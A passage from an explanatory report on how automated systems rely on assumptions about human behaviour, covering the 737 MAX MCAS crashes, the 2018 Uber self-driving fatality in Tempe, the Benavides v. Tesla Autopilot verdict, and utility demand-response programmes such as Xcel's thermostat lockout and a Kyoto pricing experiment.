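| Flight | Gap between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
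|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | About 20° | Countered several movements, then used the cutout switches | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements, but not the last few fully | Crashed, 189 dead |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered the first movement only in part, used the cutout switches, then apparently reconnected the motor | Crashed, 157 dead |

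The first officer of flight 610 asked air traffic control what altitude and speed the radar showed, which suggests that the crew had little trust in their own instruments. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, an average of at least once every 18 seconds.

On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS first ran for nine seconds, and the captain began to trim against it about 12 seconds after it had started. Even the crew that landed safely went through several trim movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down. Their captain then switched the trim motor back on, found that the problem returned almost at once, and switched it off again for the rest of the flight.

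The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 session in Boeing's own simulator in which a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic", and Boeing did not tell the FAA. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and it is openly hostile to Boeing. The session showed that a professional test pilot could take far longer than the assumed four seconds, but one session is not enough to estimate how often pilots are slow. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016, had pilots evaluate the hazard again in a simulator, and kept the rating at "major".

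### Did the crews' actions matter?

When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, investigators in the United States agreed that MCAS had helped cause the crash but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. They thought a crew that followed existing procedures could have recovered the aircraft. They also faulted the crew's use of electric trim and engine thrust, and the airline's preparation of its pilots.

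They had good evidence. Four months before the Ethiopian crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to set the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Data from the flight recorder suggests that the Ethiopian crew moved them back about half a minute before impact. One Lion Air crew had survived the same failure without the directive.

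The recovery on that earlier flight shows that a crew could save the aircraft, but Boeing's safety assessment depended on crews doing so practically every time. If the Ethiopian crew trimmed too little and reconnected the motor too soon, they did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and the assessment was still at fault. The pilots found the right switches, but by then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. That may explain why they tried the electric trim again.

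The argument about training also concerns the design. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing removed references to MCAS from the material that pilots received. It also aimed to spare pilots of older 737s any simulator training for the MAX, which made the new model easier to sell. A manufacturer can reasonably rely on training to produce the right response, but the safety case should then include that training, which Boeing was working to keep short.

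In its 2019 report, the NTSB examined whether Boeing had good grounds for its assumptions about pilot response. It could answer that without judging how well the two accident crews flew, and it stressed that the report did not analyse their actions.

### What regulators now ask

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as evidence that the regulations were defective, and it was right about pilot response. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would act correctly, and it didn't clearly tell manufacturers to consider what happens when several alerts sound at once.

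The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a failure could set off, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also asked for the same review of every other airliner type certified in the United States, and for a notice to foreign regulators. It recommended that the FAA develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots and write them into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set design standards for systems that show a crew which of many alerts to deal with first, and then to require those systems on airliners.

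The clearest progress has been on the MAX itself. Before it returned to service in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator. The FAA (2026) required further changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts of the MAX 7, one of the two newest versions, before certifying it in August, and cited the NTSB's recommendations among its reasons. The other new version, the larger MAX 10, which the FAA certified in October, has an improved angle-of-attack system. Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026) reports that the existing fleet will get this system in the coming years.

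Congress adopted part of the wider programme in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Under the act, a manufacturer seeking to certify an airliner must show that it made realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. It must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of what human-factors experts generally accept. This requirement was to take effect only after the FAA completed an expert review and issued regulations. The act also requires airline pilots with varying levels of experience to take part in operational evaluations. According to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), the MAX 10 is the first aircraft certified to the full extent of the act.

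Less is documented for other aircraft. In 2024 the FAA revised its general rule on safety assessments and issued new guidance, Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B. It covers how manufacturers should identify and justify their assumptions, data and methods, and calls for a suitable margin of caution. Such guidance would have been useful for MCAS. But the four NTSB recommendations that the FAA lists as addressed by the rule all predate the seven from 2019.

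Manufacturers have begun to supply the methods. In its 2023 review, GAMA proposed that they record every assumption about a crew's behaviour, trace it through the design and test it with suitable pilots, including the effect of surprise. In December 2024 it published a method for predicting crew errors, judging their severity and checking the predictions. GAMA's *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) covers the choice of pilots for such tests. These documents directly address the gap between test pilots and airline crews, but they are voluntary advice from an industry on checking its own work, and a manufacturer can still choose a convenient scenario.

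Progress has been slowest on helping crews sort out many alerts at once. Five years after the NTSB asked for design standards, the FAA's research advisory committee still saw an "urgent need" to establish by experiment how alerts should direct a crew's attention and guide its response (REDAC, 2024). It asked the FAA to give the project high priority so that research could begin as soon as possible.

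Simulators can still leave out conditions a crew would face. The MAX's engines have a device that limits damage after a bird strike, and in two incidents in 2023 it filled part of an aircraft with smoke. The Spokesman-Review's *Government watchdog urges FAA to address Boeing Max engine issue* reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general examined how the FAA had handled the problem. Airlines' training simulators did not adequately reproduce the device, or the smoke and fumes in the cockpit. The FAA agreed with the inspector general's recommendations, which include ensuring that airlines train pilots for smoke in the cockpit.

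## The Uber test car and the safety driver's attention

Boeing assumed that pilots would notice an unwanted movement of the stabilizer and counter it within seconds. Uber relied even more heavily on the safety drivers in its self-driving test cars. Its engineers counted on them to brake in an emergency, even though they spent most of a shift not driving. On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car.

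### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

Uber had added its own sensors and driving software to the car, a Volvo sport utility vehicle. Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was the *safety driver*, the operator who sat behind the wheel and watched. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera that faced her. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

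| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction | Driver and car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | | | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two predictions above | |
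| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Steering around her is no longer possible; software holds back braking |
| 1 | | | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
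| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software predicted an object's path from its previously recorded positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle, for example, would probably continue along its lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. As Herzberg walked across the road, the software treated her as a succession of new objects that were either standing still or moving up the next lane.

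The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only near a crosswalk, and could predict a crossing elsewhere only if it consistently tracked the person as a pedestrian. Uber's designers had in effect assumed that people cross where they should. But its instructors used motorised dummies to teach safety drivers to look out for jaywalkers, whom the drivers then met routinely on the road. Uber had left the safety driver to deal with jaywalkers, which is how Bainbridge said operators get most of their work.

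When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. That worry was reasonable, because other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and the driver could take over, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

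After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had also limited the software's braking to about 0.7 g and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. These limits mattered more than the delay. If the car had started braking within them 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have been going roughly 30 mph when it reached her.

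The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed in the simulations that its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British laboratory, re-created the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

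### The driver as an emergency brake

Without Volvo's system, Uber relied mainly on the safety driver in a sudden emergency. According to the NTSB, the company assumed that an attentive driver would recognise a hazard and take control in time. Its procedures required drivers to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal.

Until autumn 2017, each car carried one person to watch the road and another to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then made recording easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more cars on the road. Even with what Swain and Guttmann called high dependence between two people's errors, the second person would have caught about half of what the first missed. A colleague in the next seat would also have made it harder for the driver to watch a phone.

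Vasquez had plenty of reason to think the car could handle the route. She had completed this 11-mile loop 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. In 18 months, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode across all its test sites. Uber's car struck something in only two of them. It hit a bent post in one and a parked car in the other, after the operator had steered away from oncoming traffic.

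On the night of the crash, the safety driver looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap, lasted 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Her personal phone was streaming a television show throughout, and the NTSB concluded that it had distracted her. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its log recorded no such use. Her lawyers later said that she had only been listening to the show and was looking at Uber's messaging program on her work phone.

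Uber had evidence that its assumption was wrong. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. It caught them with cameras like the one in Vasquez's car, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's.

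The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to brake, and would probably have avoided her or at least hit her at a lower speed. This estimate is convincing for someone who is driving, but a safety driver also has to decide that the car is not about to brake by itself. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and waiting to be sure could use up most of a two-second window.

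### What happens to people who watch

Norman Mackworth, a Cambridge psychologist, began studying sustained attention during the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long a radar operator could search for submarines before starting to miss them. In the clock test, which he published in 1948, a pointer moved around a blank dial in one-second steps. It jumped two steps at once 12 times every half-hour for two hours, and the watcher had to press a key each time. Watchers missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Half an hour's rest restored their performance, and telling them whether they had caught each jump largely prevented the decline.

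Mackworth's watchers had a signal to detect every two and a half minutes on average, far more often than a safety driver meets an emergency. But they kept looking at the dial, while Vasquez looked away from the road. The clock test is therefore more useful as an argument against relying on a conscientious safety driver than as an explanation of this crash. The NTSB prefers the term *automation complacency*, which means monitoring a machine too little because it seldom fails. In the research it reviewed, people were worse at detecting failures when they were rare, so improving the car can make its driver less likely to notice when it fails.

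In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and four colleagues, all of whom worked for Volvo, tested whether keeping a driver's eyes on the road would solve the problem. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom took part in the two experiments most relevant here. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues analysed those two in detail in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021).

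Each participant sat behind the wheel of a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, although a hidden safety driver in the back seat was ready to control it. The Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h, about the speed of Uber's car in Tempe. The researchers had told participants to supervise the system continuously and warned them that it might not handle objects in the lane. Sixty participants had learned this in a classroom. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder on the dashboard, and a louder one if they ignored it. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

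After 30 uneventful minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing either an inflatable car or a garbage bag about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The test car did not brake or give a warning.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 drivers (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. Requiring hands on the wheel didn't affect how many drivers crashed or how soon they responded. Some drivers without that requirement hit the object before they touched the wheel. Almost all who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

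A test track probably exaggerates the effect. Participants may have trusted the researchers to keep them from harm, and the obstacle was a garbage bag rather than a person. Pipkorn and colleagues also found that only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed, but the drivers rated their trust after the event, when those who had done nothing had a reason to say they had trusted the car. Still, these drivers had been watching for half an hour rather than months, and had just heard that the car might fail in this way.

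The delay also appears in less extreme tests. In a driving simulator, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared people who drove by hand with people who supervised a system that steered and controlled the speed. The supervisors began to steer or brake significantly later, leaving less time to avoid a collision. Most people driving by hand acted before a hazard fully developed.

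### Correcting the driver

Carmakers have mostly responded by trying to make drivers pay attention. The cheapest method is to measure small turning forces on the steering wheel. Tesla used this for years with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. Force on the wheel is supposed to show that the driver's hands are there, and hands on the wheel are supposed to show that the driver is paying attention, but either inference can be wrong. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes how some owners wedged an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. Conversely, one user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said it was hard to get the car to detect a hand on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

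Even when a driver's hands are really on the wheel, they are weak evidence of attention, since Volvo's drivers crashed at similar rates with and without the hands-on rule. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American insurers fund, reported on 14 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot for a month. They set off nearly 4,000 attention warnings, and they had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of them.

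A camera that follows the driver's eyes or head measures attention more directly. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed one that sounded a chime when the safety driver had looked away for several seconds and sent the video to a supervisor. This system would have flagged Vasquez many times before she reached Herzberg, but it might not have flagged the drivers in the Volvo study who looked at the object and waited.

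If the driver doesn't respond to the first warning, most systems escalate from a message to a sound, and finally slow the car or lock the driver out of the automation. The Tesla drivers in the institute's study usually responded to the first warning, and over the month they let fewer warnings escalate. But they also did other things more often while Autopilot was on. They seem to have learned how much attention would keep the warnings from escalating. That year the institute also rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including their monitoring and warnings. It rated 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable.

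Regulators have had trouble establishing whether stricter warnings prevent crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US to strengthen Autopilot's warnings and suspend drivers from using it if they repeatedly ignored them. Four months later the US road safety agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall had been adequate, because Teslas with the new software had continued to crash.

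These measures all adjust the driver's behaviour, whereas *Trust in Automation* (2004), by John Lee and Katrina See, is about adjusting the driver's trust. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it when it will fail, and people who trust it too little switch off a machine that would help them. Calibration changes the person to fit the machine, although Lee and See thought designers should achieve much of it by making the machine's abilities and limits easier to see.

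Matching trust to *average* reliability would not have helped in Tempe. A car that handles almost every mile correctly deserves a good deal of trust on average, but a driver with that much trust will still see little reason to watch the next mile. Lee and See therefore also wanted people's trust to vary with how capable the machine is in each situation. Telling people the limits is not enough to achieve this, judging by the Volvo drivers, who had heard about objects in the lane and then had half an hour in which nothing went wrong.

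A well-timed alert might do more. Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg over four seconds, a sign that it could not reliably identify her. The tablet showed the driver only the route and the car's progress. An alert triggered by these changes could have come seconds before the one that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. But it would also have gone off for many harmless objects, and drivers learn to ignore such alarms.

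Another approach is to let the person drive and have the computer monitor them, as Fitts's group recommended for air traffic in 1951. De Winter and colleagues at Delft tried this with 91 people in a simulator. The computer tracked the driver's eyes and took control only when the driver was distracted. It did not signal when it was ready to step in, so that drivers would not come to rely on it.

### The moral crumple zone

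A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the person operating an automated system can similarly limit the damage to the technology and its owner when it fails. She called this person a *moral crumple zone* because they take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. She developed the idea from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both concentrated on the operators' mistakes.

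Vasquez took most of the legal blame. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The following year a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury considered the company's share of the blame.

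The part about control fits her less well. She knew that Uber banned phones, she could have looked at the road, and if she had, Herzberg might well have lived. The 737 MAX crews, by contrast, were fighting for control of their aircraft. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. The agency does not assign legal fault, but readers could easily mistake that order for a ranking of blame.

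Yet Uber's decisions made Vasquez's inattention more dangerous. Uber, not Vasquez, chose to switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, limit the software's braking, remove the second operator and leave the recordings unwatched. If Uber had decided any of the first three differently, Herzberg might have survived even with Vasquez looking at her phone. Elish's term describes how the law treated these decisions better than it describes Vasquez's conduct. A court punished her for looking away, but no court ruled on whether Uber should have relied on her.

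Uber faced other consequences for the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, and the company stopped all testing on public roads for nine months. At the end of 2020 it sold its self-driving division.

The changes Uber made before resuming tests are a fair list of what meaningful human control would have required in Tempe. Uber restored the second operator, limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, and used the camera to catch lapses in attention as they happened. It kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, and changed its own software to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable and to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg.

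The public also had to adapt. Herzberg had walked from a median where a decorative brick path looked like a walkway, despite signs directing people to the crosswalk. The city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on and added more signs.

### A jury divides the blame

A jury weighed a carmaker's share of responsibility in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

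McGee's conduct was hard to defend. According to Marquette University Law School, he had pressed the accelerator to drive well above the 45 mph limit, and he was using Autopilot on a road with cross traffic, against Tesla's instructions. If a driver ignored warnings to pay attention, the car issued a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. In a motion to overturn the eventual verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that he was the "sole cause" of the injuries and that it had given extensive warnings.

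The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was at fault because it let the system switch on where it was not meant to work and did too little to make sure that drivers were paying attention. A driver could clear a strikeout by putting the car into park and then back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, and nobody can know what McGee would have done after a day without Autopilot. But his 23 strikeouts showed that he was not supervising the car as attentively as the design required. Uber had the same kind of evidence about Vasquez in recordings that nobody watched.

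McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely. Stempel (2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. Most of the Volvo drivers who crashed had expected the same of their car. Tesla had encouraged such expectations by telling viewers of a 2016 company video that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons".

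In August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the responsibility on Tesla and, according to Fintool, 67 percent on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Most of what Tesla owed was punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* puts these at $200 million, on top of about $43 million in compensation. Bloom had let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages because, as Fortune (2025) quotes her, a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life".

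Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, 2026, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and in November was still asking it to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla, objecting that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety.

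## Home thermostats and electricity demand

Unlike pilots and safety drivers, a family with an air conditioner does not work for the company that runs the system. The electricity company still has to predict how the family will behave, because generation must match consumption from moment to moment. Utilities have traditionally matched the two by adjusting the output of power stations. In *demand response*, customers instead use less electricity when it is scarce, or use it at another time. In *Control for Smart Grids*, a 2011 briefing for control engineers, Samad notes that the extra electricity for a hot summer afternoon can cost more than ten times as much to generate as the steady supply that runs all day.

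A utility can switch off customers' appliances, change their settings remotely, or raise the price of electricity and let customers decide whether to use less. In all three cases, customers are part of what the utility is trying to control.

### People inside the plant

Control engineers call the thing they control the *plant*, whether it is a refinery or an aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Control* (Samad, 2020) sorts systems that involve people into four types. A *human-in-the-controller* makes control decisions, as a pilot does. In *human–machine control symbiosis*, the person and the automation share those decisions. Another type has many people and controllers affecting one another. *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems* (Samad, 2023) renamed it *humans-in-multiagent-loops*. In the remaining type, *human-in-the-plant*, the person is part of what the controller acts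 on.

Someone who turns down a thermostat is the controller of one house. To the utility, the same person is part of the plant.

To control a system, an engineer needs a model of it, including the people in it. In *New Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control*, Munir, Stankovic and colleagues write that the most important challenge in the field is fitting models of human behaviour into the mathematics of feedback. The simplest model treats the person as a *disturbance*, an outside push the controller must counteract, like a gust of wind. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Formal Models of Human Control and Interaction with Cyber-Physical Systems* gives this as an example of the "very impoverished human models" that control engineers have used for years.

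Other models give the person more tasks without giving them more decisions to make. In *Human-in-the-loop model predictive control of an irrigation canal*, van Overloop, Maestre and colleagues (2015) simulated the Dez canal in Iran, where a few operators travel between many sections. An optimisation program plans their work, and they take measurements and make adjustments. The operators serve as sensors and *actuators* (the parts that move things), and "no human decision is involved in the control".

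*An Integrated Human–Cyber–Physical Framework for Control of Microgrids* (Feng, Cucuzzella and colleagues, 2023) uses equations to describe how personal values, social norms and other people's opinions affect energy use on a small local grid. Its controller then calculates the electrical inputs together with an "optimal behavioral intervention" on the people. This represents people in more detail than treating them as an outside disturbance would. But the intervention is optimal only relative to a target that somebody has chosen, and the equations include no way for the people to help choose it.

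### What 100,000 air conditioners do

Suppose 100,000 homes each have an air conditioner that draws 3 kilowatts while running, and each unit has to run half the time to keep the house at 24°C. The units switch on and off at different times, so about 50,000 are running at any moment. Together they draw 150 megawatts (MW).

The utility now raises every setting by 2°C. All the houses are cooler than their new settings, so the units stop and the load drops to almost nothing. If it is 36°C outside and a house takes an hour to warm by 2°C, the units start again after an hour. They then run less than before, because heat enters a house in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperatures, which has shrunk from 12 degrees to 10. The load settles at 125 MW, so most of the reduction comes in the first hour.

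If the utility restores all the settings at the end of that hour, every house is too warm and all 100,000 units start together. They draw 300 MW for about 50 minutes, twice the peak that the utility postponed, and the extra consumption cancels roughly 85 percent of the energy saved. Releasing the homes in five groups, each starting once the previous one has cooled down, would hold the load between 160 and 180 MW, but the final group would start cooling almost three and a half hours after the first.

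For the same reason, a household that overrides the event cancels more than its own share of the reduction. If a fifth of the households reset their thermostats half an hour into the event, their units run without a break until the houses are cool. During that time the units draw 60 MW, twice what these homes used before the event, and cancel 40 percent of the reduction.

A utility that counts on the reduction therefore wants to predict when people will override their thermostats. *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications* (Sharma, 2025) found that, in data from 1,400 single-occupant homes, people responded to an 8°F (4.4°C) change in the setting after a median of 15 minutes, and to a 2°F change after 30. Sharma proposes that discomfort builds up until the person acts, and calls this thermal frustration. The theory predicted overrides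 better than two simpler ones on one statistical measure but no better on another, so the evidence for it is inconclusive.

A utility that relies on prices has less control over when demand changes. Samad warned that engineers must understand how long customers take to respond, because the delay affects stability. If a high price makes people switch off, and the resulting low price makes them all switch on again, demand can swing back and forth like an aircraft whose pilot corrects too late.

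### Locked thermostats in Colorado

On 30 August 2022, temperatures around Denver reached the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C), and an unexpected outage in Pueblo left the utility Xcel Energy short of power. Customers in Xcel's AC Rewards programme let the company adjust their smart thermostats. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that 22,000 of them could not change the temperature in their homes for hours.

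Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house in Arvada and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers reported 88°F (31°C) indoors. In a follow-up, Denver7 spoke to a woman in Greeley who had assumed her air conditioner was broken and paid $99 for a service call, nearly four times what the programme paid her each year.

Customers received a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year after that. Under the programme's terms, quoted by TheBlaze, they could opt out of an event at any time, except that on rare occasions "system emergencies may cause a control event that cannot be overridden." Emmett Romine, a vice president at Xcel, responded to complaints by saying that the programme was voluntary and that customers had chosen it for the incentives. He called the event "a bit uncomfortable for a short period of time" and said that participation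 helped everybody.

Romine had a good case on the contract because customers were free to choose whether to join, unlike a welfare recipient who receives an automated debt notice. The lock also had a purpose, since a utility may have to cut off whole neighbourhoods, including people who never enrolled, when supply runs short and demand does not fall. At the 1.5 kilowatts per home assumed above, 22,000 air conditioners account for 33 MW, and Xcel could count on the full reduction only if nobody overrode it.

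His reply is less convincing on what customers understood. Talarico said that he had no idea Xcel could lock him out, and Techdirt's *Colorado Residents Lose Control Of Their 'Smart' Thermostats* (2022) concluded that customers did not really know what they had signed up for. Some told KNSI (2022) that they felt dumb for joining. But this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers could not override an event, so they had good reason to think they still could. The Volvo drivers on the test track made much the same mistake, despite a warning.

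Xcel and Talarico also understood "emergency" differently. Xcel meant a shortage on the grid, while Talarico expected danger to "life, limb", or a massive wildfire. Only the account holder agrees to the contract, but everyone in the house gets hot, including guests and anyone whose health suffers in heat.

The households could have kept meaningful control without a veto over every event. They would have needed to know beforehand that this event was different, how long it might last and how hot the house could get, and to be able to override it if someone was at risk. In its *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022), published ten weeks after the lockout, Xcel reported more than 6,300 new AC Rewards participants in nine months, a figure that excludes customers who quit, and did not mention the lockout. Xcel was also developing a programme that would send messages before and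 after each event and compare customers with one another to persuade them to use less electricity.

### Asking and charging in Kyoto

Persuading people to use less electricity costs little and leaves them in control of their thermostats. In *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018) tested how long persuasion works by comparing it with high prices in an experiment near Kyoto, Japan, in the summer of 2012 and the following winter. They wrote to all 40,710 residential customers in the area and offered a free smart meter, a display and 24,000 yen, then about $240. Of the 1,659 who agreed, 691 met the conditions, which included having internet access and no generating equipment of their own.

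The researchers randomly assigned 154 households to receive appeals and 384 to pay higher prices. The other 153 got the equipment and the money but neither treatment. When the forecast for a weekday was hot enough in summer or cold enough in winter, both treatment groups received a message at 4 p.m. the day before. The appeal group received a request to use less electricity during certain hours, which were 1 to 4 p.m. in summer. The price group received notice that the price in those hours would rise from about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour to 65, 85 or 105 cents. Each cycle of three treatment days included every price once, in random order.

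| Cycle of three days | Appeal, summer | Price, summer | Appeal, winter | Price, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 3% | 18% | 2% | 19% |
| 3 | 0% | 16% | 0% | 15% |
| 4 | 1% | 14% | 3% | 15% |
| 5 | 0% | 12% | 1% | 15% |
| 6 | | | 2% | 16% |
| 7 | | | 1% | 15% |

The percentages show how much less electricity each group used in the peak hours than the households that got neither treatment. After the first cycle, the effect of the appeals was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It returned in full after a break of about three months, then faded just as quickly. The effect of the prices lasted, though it was smaller in the final cycle of the summer. All the days in that cycle fell in September, when Japanese households use less air conditioning.

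In summer, households also cut their use more when the price was higher, by 14 percent at 65 cents and by almost 17 percent at 105 cents. In the three hours on either side of the summer peak, the price group still used about 6 percent less than the untreated households, whereas the air conditioners in the example made up for their reduced use later. The group went on saving electricity after the high prices had ended. In a follow-up survey, these households reported more economical habits, and Ito and colleagues found no evidence that buying more efficient appliances explained the savings.

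The participants were volunteers, about 4 percent of the people who received the letter, and they may have been unusually willing to respond. Random assignment makes the comparison between appeals and prices trustworthy, but a utility should be more cautious about expecting a 17 percent cut from everybody. Utility Dive reports a similar pattern in a Texas field experiment, where very high peak prices cut consumption by 14 percent and information had little effect.

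A planner who measured the response to appeals in the first three days would put 8 percent into the model and be badly wrong a few events later. After an autumn without appeals, 8 percent would be right again. A pilot's response varies with the aircraft, and an engineer can measure it for each one, but a utility's appeals change the response it is trying to measure. Appeals are therefore best kept for rare emergencies. Xcel Energy (2025) made one on a very hot day that August, asking Colorado customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher and to put off using major appliances until after 10 p.m.

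### What an override button changes

A household facing a high price can still set its thermostat as it likes. A Kyoto household that ignored the 105-cent price and ran a 3-kilowatt air conditioner for half of the three hours would have paid about $3.60 more than usual, which is a small sum for some families but not for others. Xcel also charges many Colorado households more at peak times. According to Colorado Public Radio's *Xcel is changing when it charges more for peak-time energy use* (2025), they can opt out and pay a flat rate, which is higher than the off-peak price.

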